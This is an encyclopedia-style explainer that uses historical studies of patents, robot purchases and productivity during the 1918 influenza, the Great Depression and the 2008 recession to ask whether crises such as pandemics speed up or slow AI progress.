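# Whether crises such as pandemics change the pace of AI progress

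## What it means for a crisis to change the pace of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as translating a text, reading an X-ray or writing software. Its strongest systems have improved quickly since the early 2010s, when researchers began using graphics chips to train large neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. A crisis here means a shock that the AI field did not cause, such as a pandemic, war or economic slump. Such crises have occurred both during this period and in the earlier decades of computing, and people often credit them with speeding up technology. The claim that a crisis changed the pace of AI can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

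### Capability, research activity, adoption and direction

Capability is what the best AI systems can do, as measured by tests. It rises, for example, when a new model solves mathematics problems that no model could solve the year before. The frontier is the most capable systems at a given time and the work that produces them.

Research activity is the amount of work being done, including papers written, experiments run and people working. Suppose AI researchers, stuck at home, post a fifth more papers in one spring than in the spring before. Activity has increased, but capability may not have, since the extra papers may be old projects that the researchers found time to finish.

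Adoption is how many people and organisations use a technology, and how much they use it. A hospital whose receptionists are off sick may add a chatbot to its booking line within a week, using one that may be several years old. The direction of research is which problems researchers work on. A team that switches from recognising street scenes to finding pneumonia in chest scans has changed direction, but may be progressing no faster than before.

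These quantities affect one another, usually with a delay. Money from new customers pays for more computing power the next year, which may lead to better systems the year after. They can also move in opposite directions. A team that leaves general methods to work on an emergency adds to the count of papers but slightly reduces work at the frontier. Adoption is by far the easiest of the four to see from outside, which probably explains why people who watch offices and schools change suddenly conclude that the technology itself is advancing faster.

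### How a crisis reaches the inputs

AI capability depends on five inputs: compute (the computing power used to build and run AI systems), algorithms, data, researchers and money. Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that they give the same result with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The 90% confidence interval ran from 2 to 22 months, so the estimate is rough, although the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that all fall between six and eight months. Spending has grown even faster at some companies. In *Our latest work* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the AI company Anthropic's compute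 and infrastructure spending at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A pandemic, a war or a slump can reach each input by several routes. The entries below are plausible mechanisms, not measured effects.

| Input | Pandemic | War | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip plants and ports close; demand for online services jumps | Fighting cuts off factories, shipping or fuel; armies buy first | Firms postpone data centres; idle chips get cheaper |
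| Algorithms | Informal exchange between researchers thins out | Secrecy slows the spread of methods; military problems get priority | Laboratories drop speculative projects |
| Data | Life moves online and leaves more text and video; older records no longer match behaviour | Governments block data at borders; armies collect new kinds | Firms spend less on labelling and licences |
| Researchers | Illness, childcare, closed borders | Conscription, emigration, recruitment into defence work | Lay-offs and hiring freezes; more people stay at university |
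| Money | Emergency public funds | Defence budgets rise; private investors may retreat | Revenue and investment fall |

Several cells contain opposing forces, so such a list can't show the net effect. The balance between the inputs has also shifted lately, because AI systems now do part of the research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports one sign of this: contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort work on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. If that trend holds, a pandemic that keeps people at home would affect less of the research labour than in 2020, while a shortage of chips or electricity would affect more of it.

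### What researchers thought half the input would have cost

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how much each input matters. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In one question, respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if only half as much of an input had been available. For compute, they instead considered costs falling about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The survey's forecasts of human-level AI assumed no major disruption to science.

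Respondents thought that the slower fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. They still gave every input a substantial role. Grace and colleagues took this fairly even spread as evidence against the common view that cheap computing dominates the other inputs.

The 2022 wave of the same survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), reports exact medians. It asked how much less progress respondents would expect with, for instance, 500 researchers instead of 1,000, or a fall in computing costs by a factor of 5 instead of 20. The median respondent expected 60% less progress with the slower fall in computing costs, 50% less with either half the work on training data or half the algorithmic progress, 35% less with half the funding and 25% less with half the researchers.

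These figures are opinions, and not very reliable ones. Answers varied widely in 2023, and Grace and colleagues found so many answers of exactly 0% or 100% that they suspected some respondents had misunderstood the question. Algorithms tied for second place in 2022 but came near last in 2023, so the order near the bottom is unstable too. The journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025, includes the finding about computing costs but not the ranking at the bottom. The 2022 medians also add up to 220%, so they cannot be shares of a whole, partly because the inputs affect each other. A reader commenting on the forum post *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objected that splitting past progress into parts cannot predict what a halt in compute growth would do, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

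With those warnings, the medians can be roughly converted into months of lost progress. If the losses were spread evenly over the decade, losing half of all research effort for one year would set progress back by about three months. A year in which computing costs fell only half as far as usual would set it back by about seven.

### The rival claims

One view is that crises speed up only the adoption of AI. Arun Ramchandran, an executive at the IT services company Hexaware, wrote in The Enterprisers Project's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022): "The pandemic did not accelerate the development of AI; it accelerated its adoption." Ramchandran gave examples of faster adoption, though some have little to do with AI (a snack company built an online shop in 30 days). The claim about development came with no evidence, only the heading "Core AI technology is evolving all by itself". It may still be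 right, because a crisis gives firms a reason to buy existing technology, which takes weeks, whereas developing new methods takes years.

Others think that crises speed up research because urgent need brings funding, suspends slow procedures and gets people who would otherwise never have met working on the same problem. One objection is that this speeds up work on the emergency's own problems, perhaps by taking people away from others, so the effect on frontier AI research depends on whether the emergency requires it.

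A third position, the autonomous trend view, is that capability follows its own trend, largely untouched by outside events. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued this for computing, which he says kept to its curve through wars and depressions. One possible reason is that many laboratories and countries contribute to progress, so others can make up for a setback in one place. A fourth view, opposed to the other three, is that severe crises slow everything. Its proponents accept that a mild shock may help, but argue that urgency cannot make up for destroyed factories, scattered researchers or empty budgets. They therefore think the size of the shock matters more than its kind.

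Part of the disagreement comes from an older question about why technologies get cheaper. Moore's law, in the general sense used here, holds that costs fall exponentially with time. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture, holds that costs fall by a fixed share each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A burst of crisis demand leaves the trend unchanged under Moore's law, but under Wright's law it brings the next cost reduction forward, so adoption and progress can't be treated as separate.

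Moore's law and Wright's law are almost impossible to tell apart when production grows steadily. Suppose costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, as Wright's law describes, and cumulative production doubles every two years. Costs then fall 20% every two years, which also fits Moore's law. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested both laws on 51 products and technologies and found that they forecast about equally well, because production usually grows smoothly. They also showed that the effect of experience can be estimated more precisely when production growth varies more, as it does in crises. They recommend Moore's law for business-as-usual forecasts and Wright's law for policy questions, provided that experience causes the fall in cost. Causation may also run the other way, since cheaper goods sell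 more.

### Level shifts and slope changes

A crisis can cause a level shift in AI progress, a one-off gain or loss after which progress continues at its old rate, or a slope change, a lasting change in the rate itself. Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 100 and rises 14 points a year, reaching 170 after five years. If a crisis causes a level shift by halving progress for one year, the index reaches 163 instead and stays 7 points, or six months, behind its old path permanently. If a crisis causes a slope change by raising the yearly gain by a tenth, to 15.4 points, the index reaches 177 after five years. Its lead over the old path grows to 14 points after ten years and keeps widening. Even a slope change too small to notice in its first year eventually outweighs a large level shift.

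Real indices wobble, and the hard part is to tell either pattern from the wobble. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model technological change as a random walk with drift:

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + noise

In their study, y is the logarithm of a technology's unit cost, μ (the drift) is its average yearly change, and the noise is a random shock with a typical size K. Earlier work on Moore's law mostly fitted a fixed line with scatter around it. In that model, a bad year has no effect on later years, which scatter around the same line. In the random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so the level at time t is the starting level, plus μ times t, plus the sum of every shock so far. Lost progress therefore stays lost unless later favorable shocks make up for it. This means an ordinary shock is a level shift. A slope change would be a change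 in μ, which the model takes to be constant.

Farmer and Lafond checked that assumption against the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to milk. They placed themselves at each past date, made more than 6,000 forecasts from short stretches of data and compared them with what followed. Errors fell when they used longer stretches of the past, as one would expect if drifts mostly stay the same, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if slopes had changed often. They did see breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. This is fairly good support for the autonomous trend view, with two reservations. The data measure costs rather than what AI can do. Farmer and Lafond had also dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, so the sample leans towards technologies with a steady record.

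Their formula for the forecast error is useful for judging crises. To forecast τ years ahead, one takes today's level and adds τ times the average change over the past m years. Two things go wrong. The shocks of the next τ years pile up, which contributes K² × τ to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is itself a little off, and the mistake grows with every year ahead, which contributes K² × τ²/m. Together:

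expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Suppose the yearly noise in the invented index is 3 points and the forecaster has four years of past changes. The squared error of a one-year forecast is then 9 × (1 + 1/4) = 11.25, so the typical error is about 3.4 points. A year at half speed would leave the index 7 points short, about twice the typical error. Chance alone would produce so large a shortfall about one time in fifty, so an observer could reasonably conclude that something had happened, but not what it was.

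Five years ahead, the squared error is 9 × (5 + 25/4) = 101.25, so the typical error is about 10 points. The lasting 10% speed-up has added only 7 points by then, so the earlier trend alone cannot reveal it. Waiting longer does not help, because the error grows faster than the gain however long the wait. With four years of data, the estimate of the drift is uncertain by 1.5 points a year, while the speed-up adds 1.4 points a year.

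These calculations assume that the size of the noise is known, which makes a change of pace look easier to detect than it is. If the forecaster has to estimate the noise from the same four years, the expected squared error triples, and chance produces a 7-point shortfall about one time in sixteen. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, and that squared errors in their data were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with yearly noise roughly three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement. An AI index with that ratio would have noise of 10 or 11 points, so a year with no progress would barely stand out from ordinary variation.

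### The missing comparison

The effect of a crisis is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, but one way to estimate it is to extend the trend from before the crisis. Besides the errors just described, this method attributes to the crisis the effects of everything else that changed in the same year, such as a new chip or a new training method.

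Economists often prefer to compare groups. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Suppose that 10% of firms in regions with long lockdowns used AI before a pandemic and 18% did two years later, while in regions with short lockdowns the share rose from 8% to 12%. The first group gained 8 percentage points, but 4 of those would probably have come anyway, since the second group gained 4 with little lockdown. The remaining 4 points are the estimated effect of the lockdowns.

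The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the crisis. Similar trends in earlier years make this more believable but don't prove it. Spillovers can also make the estimate too low, for example when software firms build a tool for locked-down customers and then sell it everywhere, so that the comparison group gains too. Effects that are the same for both groups, such as those of a worldwide chip shortage, cancel out when one group's change is subtracted from the other's. The method therefore measures only the extra effect of greater exposure, which can be much smaller or larger than the whole effect of the crisis.

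To estimate how a crisis affected AI adoption, research activity or research direction, researchers can usually compare groups with different exposure to it, such as firms, countries, scientific fields, or parents and people without children. This is harder for frontier capability because the handful of companies that produce it buy similar chips, hire from one another and read the same papers, so a shock to one soon reaches the others. With no unaffected frontier for comparison, estimates have to rely mostly on the trend before the crisis, which has wide margins of error.

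## The 1918 influenza and later epidemics

The influenza of autumn 1918 reached most large American cities within a few weeks. The cities closed schools, banned gatherings and imposed quarantines, and some kept these measures in place much longer than others. Economists can use that variation to test whether keeping people apart slows invention. AI did not yet exist, so the evidence concerns research activity in general and does not directly measure progress at the frontier of any one technology.

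### Patents in 50 American cities

Berkes, Deschenes and colleagues (2025), in *Lockdowns and Innovation*, studied 50 cities whose inventors filed 39% of American patents in 1910. For each month from 1910 to 1926, they counted each city's patent applications that were later granted. Because they dated patents by application, delays at the patent office do not distort the results. They added up the days of each type of restriction, so a city that closed its schools and banned gatherings for the same 45 days counts as having 90. The totals ran from 28 days in St Paul to 170 in Kansas City. No city fell between 82 and 99 days, and they used this gap to divide the sample into 18 cities with more than 90 days and 32 with fewer.

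They then compared how patents per resident changed in the two groups (the difference-in-differences method), allowing for seasons, national trends and regional growth. In their main estimate, which covers 1916 to 1920, longer restrictions raised patenting by 7.4% from September 1918 onwards (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 13.1%). For a city with average output, that is about two extra patents a month.

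During the pandemic, from September 1918 to March 1919, cities with long restrictions patented about 6% more than expected from the comparison with other cities. The margin of error includes zero, so we can conclude only that their patenting did not fall detectably relative to the other cities. From April 1919 the advantage was 7 to 12%, depending on the statistical model, with the highest estimate coming from the full 1910–1926 data. The difference between the two periods could easily be chance, so the advantage may have begun in autumn 1918 and continued.

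The result holds up fairly well. Patenting followed similar paths in both groups before the pandemic. When Berkes and colleagues left out one city at a time, the estimate stayed between 6% and 9%, and moving the dividing line anywhere between 78 and 143 days changed little. The result is weaker when the model gives each city its own long-run trend, which lowers the estimate to 6.3% with a margin of error that includes zero. However, fitting 50 separate trends to five years of data would make almost any estimate imprecise.

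### Why longer restrictions might have helped

Berkes and colleagues suggest that a coordinated response to the epidemic encouraged patenting, even though longer restrictions could limit the ideas inventors pick up from people nearby. In their account, the response kept businesses and their research teams intact and gave firms steadier expectations, so firms were more willing to pay for invention once the disease had passed. The researchers could not test this directly because they had no data on firms' expectations or finances.

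The patent results offer indirect evidence that the survival of organisations mattered. The effect was about 20% for patents with several inventors and 6% for those with one. It reached 26% for patents with several inventors that were held by a company or another outside owner, the kind of work that depends most on an organisation surviving. Patents rose 21% in electricity and 15% in mechanical engineering, fields that were growing quickly and needed backers willing to take risks. But they also rose 24% in textiles and paper, which fits this explanation less well, and the other five categories showed no clear effect.

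Evidence from the wider economy is mixed. *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2020) estimated that fast and strict restrictions halved peak mortality and cut total excess deaths by 24 to 34%, which would have protected firms too. But *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth* (Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi, 2020) found that the cities with longer restrictions had already been growing faster before the pandemic. After allowing for this, it described the effect of restrictions on economic growth as "a noisy zero". The patent data also give little support to the idea that longer restrictions worked by saving lives. Within the same region, cities with longer restrictions had only about 20 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than the others, with a standard error of 58.

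### What the city comparison leaves out

Every city in the sample had influenza and imposed some restrictions, so the 7.4% is the effect of longer restrictions compared with shorter ones. It would be the same even if patenting had fallen by a fifth in every city. Berkes and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of the disease itself in a check on 43 cities with mortality data, where they found no statistically clear relation between how deadly an outbreak was and patenting. People in cities with short restrictions may also have stayed at home by choice, in which case behavior in the two groups differed less than their laws did.

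The First World War makes it harder still to estimate the pandemic's total effect. Patenting peaked in early 1917, just before the United States entered the war, fell until October or November 1918, around the time of the armistice, and then rebounded sharply. With only the national figures, one could credit the rebound to the end of the war or to the passing of the worst wave of influenza. Uneven war orders across cities could also distort the comparison between cities. Berkes and colleagues addressed this by comparing patents within the same technology class, and still found an effect of 6 to 7%.

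Patents are also a rough measure of progress, because a patent count gives an improved stove the same weight as a new kind of radio valve, and inventors never patent some of their best ideas. For "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, the estimates were 6% and 9%, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is some evidence that the extra inventions included important ones, but there is no evidence that any particular technology advanced faster.

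### Closing the saloons

A longer disruption of social life had the opposite effect. In *Bar Talk*, Andrews (2021) studied American states that banned alcohol before federal Prohibition began in 1920. Skilled workers from different firms discussed their work in saloons. A state ban closed the saloons in "wet" counties, where alcohol had been legal, but changed little in counties that were already "dry". Andrews compared wet and dry counties within the same state, and included only those whose own alcohol laws had been stable for years, so that changes in local attitudes would not be mistaken for effects of the ban.

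After the ban, wet counties produced 8 to 18% fewer patents a year than the comparison predicts. The loss was greatest in the first three years, and patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years. Andrews's *Bar Talk*, a Cato Institute summary of a 2023 draft, put the drop higher, at 13 to 35%, with recovery in five or six years. Lost conversation is a convincing explanation because patenting by women, who rarely went to saloons, barely fell, and the drop was smaller where people could also meet in barbershops. Failed referendums on Prohibition had no effect on patenting, so growing hostility to alcohol was not enough to reduce it without the closures.

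The number of patents recovered, but there was a lasting change in the technologies inventors worked on. Inventors in wet counties moved further from the technologies they had patented in before than those in dry counties did. The reason is less certain because Andrews changed the explanation between drafts. In 2021, Andrews attributed the change to inventors finding new collaborators. By 2023, Andrews found that experienced inventors struggled to find new collaborators and kept working with their old ones.

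Berkes and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results mainly to the kind and length of the restrictions. School closures, the most common measure in 1918, probably did little to stop inventors from talking to each other. Most restrictions also lasted only weeks, whereas a state ban closed saloons for years. This explanation seems plausible, and it would mean that the length of a disruption matters more than its severity. Scientists' remote work in 2020 lasted much longer than the 1918 measures, but scientists had email and video calls.

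### Patents after other pandemics

Measuring the effect of pandemics requires a comparison with years or countries without them. In *The Road to Economic Recovery*, Wang, Zhang and Verousis attempted this using patents in the G7 countries from 1900 to 2012. They covered six pandemics that each killed at least 100,000 people, from the encephalitis lethargica outbreak that began in 1915 to the H1N1 influenza of 2009. They concluded that a pandemic disrupts innovation for about seven years and that most of the damage falls on information and communication technology.

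If that were right, it would be bad for computing, but their own estimates give it little support. The estimates are positive for the first five years, and clearly so in the second year. They turn negative only in years six and seven, when the margins of error include zero. They then swing from about 45% below the expected level in year seven to about 50% above it in year eight, which is hard to explain as the aftermath of a disease. The model doesn't control for worldwide events in a given year, and six pandemics that struck all the countries at once provide few independent tests. A depression or an oil crisis some years after an outbreak would therefore look like a consequence of it.

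### Robots after SARS, H1N1, MERS and Ebola

Research on more recent epidemics has looked mainly at adoption. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Pandemics and Automation*, Saadi Sedik and Yoo (2021) examined purchases of industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint and move parts in factories, across 18 industries in 40 countries. They identified which countries were affected by four epidemics between 2003 and 2014 (SARS, H1N1, MERS and Ebola) in the year of each outbreak. For that year and each of the next four, they estimated how many more robots firms in affected countries had installed than expected, controlling for fixed differences between countries and industries, past installations and world economic growth.

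The table gives the extra robots per 1,000 employees, added up from the year of the outbreak, with standard errors in brackets.

| Years after the outbreak | All epidemics | Epidemics with many cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 (0.07) | −0.02 (0.14) |
| 1 | 0.12 (0.12) | 0.31 (0.24) |
| 2 | 0.36 (0.20) | 0.65 (0.39) |
| 3 | 0.65 (0.29) | 1.36 (0.53) |
| 4 | 0.68 (0.35) | 1.49 (0.60) |

Epidemics had no detectable effect on robot installations in the first two years, as one would expect when firms need time to choose, order and install machines. After four years, firms had installed 0.68 more robots per 1,000 employees than they would have without an epidemic, an increase of about 20%. The average industry in the sample installed 0.8 a year, so the gain was slightly less than one year's normal purchases. Almost all of it had come by the third year, which looks more like a one-time increase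 than a lasting change in the growth rate, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure. The effect was about twice as large for epidemics with many cases, and it was also clear for those that coincided with weak economic growth. The estimates for mild epidemics were negative but too imprecise to mean much.

*Can Pandemic-Induced Job Uncertainty Stimulate Automation?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) models why a pandemic might increase automation. Robots don't catch viruses, so a firm that fears losing workers to illness has a reason to automate. The same fear also reduces spending across the economy, which makes new machines less worth buying. The first effect is stronger in their model, but a model can show only that the mechanism is possible.

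The robot estimate has a serious weakness. H1N1 accounts for more than half of the cases in which an industry was in an affected country, and it arrived in 2009, during the global financial crisis. It reached 37 of the 40 countries, so there were almost no unaffected countries for comparison. Controls for single years would have absorbed most of H1N1's effect, so Saadi Sedik and Yoo controlled for five-year periods instead. Their estimate of H1N1's effect may therefore include the effect of anything else that happened worldwide around 2009, including the recovery in robot purchases after the crisis. Economists have separately found that recessions push firms to automate.

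Saadi Sedik and Yoo found that controlling for recessions made little difference to their estimates of how epidemics affect robot purchases. Leaving out H1N1 gave estimates of similar size but much less precision. The remaining epidemics included Ebola, whose "affected" countries were Spain, Britain, Italy and the United States. These had only a handful of cases between them, and it is hard to believe that those cases led carmakers to buy robots. The result for severe epidemics is more credible because it uses differences in how hard each country was hit. Robot purchases also vary a good deal without any epidemic. The International Federation of Robotics counted more than 600,000 new factory robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before (IFR 2026).

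Adoption may also fade when the technology is easy to drop. Saka, Eichengreen and Aksoy (2022), in *Epidemic Exposure, Financial Technology, and the Digital Divide*, combined surveys of about 250,000 people in 140 countries with records of epidemics. People exposed to an epidemic made more use of online and mobile banking and switched from branches to cash machines, but only temporarily. A customer can go back to the branch the following month, whereas a factory that has bought a welding robot will probably use it for years. AI software is more like mobile banking, at least until a firm has rebuilt its work around the software.

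The robot results show that firms bought more robots after an epidemic, not that robots improved. The 1918 patents are not evidence of faster adoption, since many patented inventions never sell. The proposed explanations also assign opposite effects to uncertainty. If Berkes and colleagues are right, longer restrictions helped invention by reducing uncertainty, whereas in Leduc and Liu's model uncertainty drives firms to automate. An epidemic that raises uncertainty could therefore increase sales of existing machines while making firms more cautious about paying to invent new ones.

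## Economic slumps: the 1930s and 2008

Economic slumps, in which output and employment fall across a whole economy, affect firms in two opposing ways, much as the pandemic does in Leduc and Liu's model. Companies pay for research largely out of profits, and for new equipment out of profits and loans, so they tend to have less money for both when sales fall and banks stop lending.

But a slump also makes change cheaper. A factory that closes for four weeks to install a new production line loses four weeks of sales in a boom, but much less if half its machines are already idle. Managers with few orders to fill have more time to look for savings, and bankruptcy removes some of the firms with the oldest methods. Economists trace this idea to Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in the 1930s about "creative destruction".

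The idea is mainly about replacing old methods with better ones that already exist, so it predicts faster adoption rather than faster invention. Even then, a firm has to find the money for the new line and expect enough future customers to justify it.

### Productivity in the 1930s

*The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) argues that American technology advanced more between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period of the country's history, even though those years included the Great Depression. The main evidence is growth in multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists use this growth as a rough measure of better technology and organisation, because extra workers and machines cannot explain it. The table shows its yearly rate outside farming, calculated from the data of the economists John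 Kendrick and Robert Solow.

| Period | Kendrick's data | Solow's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 2.02% | 0.78% |
| 1929–1941 | 2.31% | 2.36% |
| 1941–1948 | 1.29% | 0.89% |

The result depends on using 1941 as the end point. Kendrick had compared 1929 with 1937 and concluded that productivity grew more slowly in the 1930s than in the 1920s. However, unemployment was 14.3% in 1937, against 3.2% in 1929, and productivity usually looks lower when firms have idle capacity. Field preferred 1941, when unemployment was down to 9.9% and rearmament was still small, with only 2.5% of US military spending for 1941–1945 taking place that year. Unemployment of 9.9% is still high, so the comparison probably slightly understates productivity growth in the 1930s.

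Kendrick's and Solow's data both put productivity growth in the 1930s ahead of the 1920s, but by different margins. If productivity had kept growing at its 1920s rate until 1941, the economy would have produced about 3% less from the same labour and capital on Kendrick's figures, and about 17% less on Solow's. The 3% gap is small enough for modest errors in the data to matter.

The economist Robert Gordon has also disputed the ranking. He argued that firms kept old buildings and machines in use for longer when investment was low, so they had more capital than the standard figures show, and less of their output growth was due to productivity. With this and other adjustments, productivity grew by 1.13% a year in 1950–1964 and 1.05% in 1928–1950. Field replied that worn-out equipment does less work and contains fewer improvements, and that Gordon had not allowed for either.

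American industrial research grew in the 1930s, as productivity did. Companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year from 1929 to 1936, up from 66 a year from 1919 to 1928. The number of research scientists and engineers grew by 73% between 1929 and 1933, while employment in other occupations fell sharply. Research employment in manufacturing then rose from 10,918 in 1933 to 27,777 in 1940. Some products of this research, such as nylon and Teflon, earned most of their money after the Second World War. Field thinks laboratories in the 1930s developed techniques that firms were still using in the 1950s and 1960s.

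This shows that rapid progress is possible in a slump, but not that the slump caused it. Field attributed the record partly to luck and thought that advances in chemicals, aviation, electrical machinery and long-distance communication went ahead "largely independently of the Depression". That is close to the autonomous trend view that Kurzweil holds for computing. Governments also helped by building roads, which made lorries and suburban housing more productive.

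Railways are the clearest case of a slump forcing improvement. They had little money for new equipment, and their capital shrank after 1931, so managers reorganised what they had. Railway productivity growth rose from 1.63% a year in the 1920s to 2.91% in 1929–1941. Factories are a less convincing case. Closures of the least efficient car plants raised the industry's average productivity, but this can happen without any plant improving. Field also argued that much of such a gain would disappear once demand returned and weaker plants reopened.

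### Bank failures and inventors

National totals mix the effect of the Depression with whatever else was happening to technology. Because some places suffered much more than others, *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) compares American counties. It divides them by whether at least one local bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933, as happened in 71% of them, and compares the change in patenting in the two groups. The comparison controls for fixed differences between counties and for anything that affected a whole state in a given decade. The main sample contains 1.4 million patents filed from 1910 to 1949.

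Independent inventors, who kept their patents or assigned them to other individuals rather than to a company, produced 65% of patents in 1910–1929. They rarely borrowed from banks and relied instead on their own savings and on wealthy people nearby. Bank failures still harmed them, probably because local investors lost money and because bankers had often introduced inventors to investors.

Independent patenting fell by 13% more in counties with bank suspensions than in counties without. The two groups had followed similar paths before 1930, and the gap opened in 1930–1934 and lasted for 70 years. Falls in land prices also predicted the decline in patenting, but unemployment and falls in retail sales did not. This suggests that inventors lacked capital rather than customers, but doesn't prove it, because the unemployment figures come from 1937 and may poorly reflect the worst years. Patenting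 fell most among young inventors and those with no earlier patents.

Unlike patenting by independent inventors, patenting by companies did not change detectably overall in the affected counties. It fell by 3.4% at firms that had never patented before but rose by 6.4% at large established ones. The increase at large firms was greatest among young and inexperienced inventors, the same kinds of people who had stopped patenting alone. Babina and colleagues infer that large firms hired inventors who could no longer support themselves. More inventors moved from independent to company patents in Chicago's Cook County, which had the highest rate of bank failure of any American urban area, than in any other county.

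Firms with research laboratories were better protected. According to Babina and colleagues' summary, Nanda and Nicholas (2014) found in *Did bank distress stifle innovation during the Great Depression?* that the loss of innovation among these firms was fairly limited and fell mostly in industries that depended heavily on outside finance. A company that funds its laboratory from its own earnings can keep it open when the local bank fails. This helps explain how the laboratories Field describes could expand while so many inventors gave up.

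The lost patents were mostly minor ones. Total later citations to patents by independent inventors in the affected counties stayed about the same relative to other counties, because the decline was concentrated among rarely cited inventions. In Cook County, patents fell by 29% between the 1920s and the 1930s, but total later citations rose by 34%. The evidence on the best inventions is less settled, since they also declined when the analysis does not control for population.

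As with the 1918 restrictions, comparing counties misses any effect the crisis had on all of them. The same study's national counts give some idea of that effect. Independent inventors filed 227,000 patents in the 1920s and 133,000 in the 1930s, while company filings rose from 156,000 to 172,000, so the total fell by about a fifth. Some of that decline might have happened anyway, because technologies were becoming too complex for people working alone. The Depression probably accelerated a shift towards company research that had already begun.

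### Job advertisements after 2008

The financial crisis of 2007–2009, often called the Great Recession, allows a closer look at technology adoption. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, asked whether it pushed firms to replace routine work with computers and more skilled staff. They used the text of nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 American metropolitan areas. An employer that installs software to do routine paperwork will want clerks with different skills, so the requirements in its job advertisements should change.

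Comparing areas by their actual job losses would be misleading, because an employer's decision to automate can itself cause job losses. So Hershbein and Kahn predicted each area's losses from the industries it had before the crisis. If construction employment collapsed nationally, for example, an area with many builders counted as hard hit regardless of how many of its own builders lost their jobs. They then compared an area at the 90th percentile of predicted losses with one at the 10th. Between 2007 and 2009, unemployment rose about 2 percentage points more in the harder-hit area.

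Employers in a hard-hit area became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for a given level of education or experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to ask for computer or analytical skills, relative to employers in a less affected area. Most of the difference remained in 2015, when employment in the two kinds of area had largely converged. Businesses in harder-hit areas also bought relatively more personal computers, and the firms that raised their requirements tended to invest more.

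In clerical, administrative and sales jobs, employers raised their requirements, wages grew modestly and employment held up. In routine factory jobs, lay-offs increased and employment stayed low, but requirements changed little. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that firms replaced factory workers with technology and gave office staff more demanding work alongside the technology.

Employers may also ask for a degree when many people are looking for work, even if the job doesn't need one, and drop the demand when applicants become scarce. *Downskilling*, a study of employers' requirements over the business cycle, provides evidence for this. Each fall of 1 percentage point in local unemployment went with a fall of about 0.27 points in the share of jobs requiring a bachelor's degree, even for the same job title at the same firm. A boom in American gas drilling, which tightened nearby labour markets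 for reasons unrelated to technology, had a similar effect.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A surplus of applicants cannot easily explain the purchases of computers, or the differences that remained after unemployment had converged. But Hershbein and Kahn had only one year of advertisements from before the crisis, so they could not check directly whether requirements were already rising faster in the areas that were later hit hard. Personal computers were also a mature technology by 2008, so the study supports the claim that slumps speed up the replacement of old methods, but not the claim that they produce new ones.

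### Adoption across the whole economy

Studies of national economies have reached a less favourable conclusion. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, collected records of how 26 technologies spread through British and American industry between 1947 and 2003, including tunnel kilns, computer typesetting and CT scanners. If m is the share of potential users that have adopted a technology, they measured the speed of its spread as the yearly change in

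ln(m / (1 − m))

which is the logarithm of the ratio of adopters to non-adopters. This is convenient because adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. On a standard curve of that kind the measure stays constant, so a change in it indicates something other than the technology's normal progress. In practice the speed also declines as a technology ages, and they controlled for that.

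Researchers found that when output per person was 1% below its trend, the speed at which a technology spread was lower by about 0.037. If 20% of firms use a new machine and the speed is normally 0.3 a year, the share would reach about 25% after one year. With output 3% below trend, the speed would fall to about 0.19 and the share would reach only 23%.

There is less data on the Great Recession itself. Anzoategui and colleagues studied the spread of three internet technologies (broadband, buying online and selling online) among British firms. In 2009 the spread was about 75% slower than average, after adjusting for the technologies' age. It later recovered to about 10% slower than average.

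They then built a model of the American economy in which firms spend money on research, which creates technologies, and on adoption, which puts them to use. In the model, a financial crisis makes people prefer safe assets to risky ones. Investment becomes more expensive and demand falls, so firms cut both kinds of spending. The central bank would normally lower interest rates, but it cannot lower them much once they are near zero, as they were after 2008, so firms cut even more.

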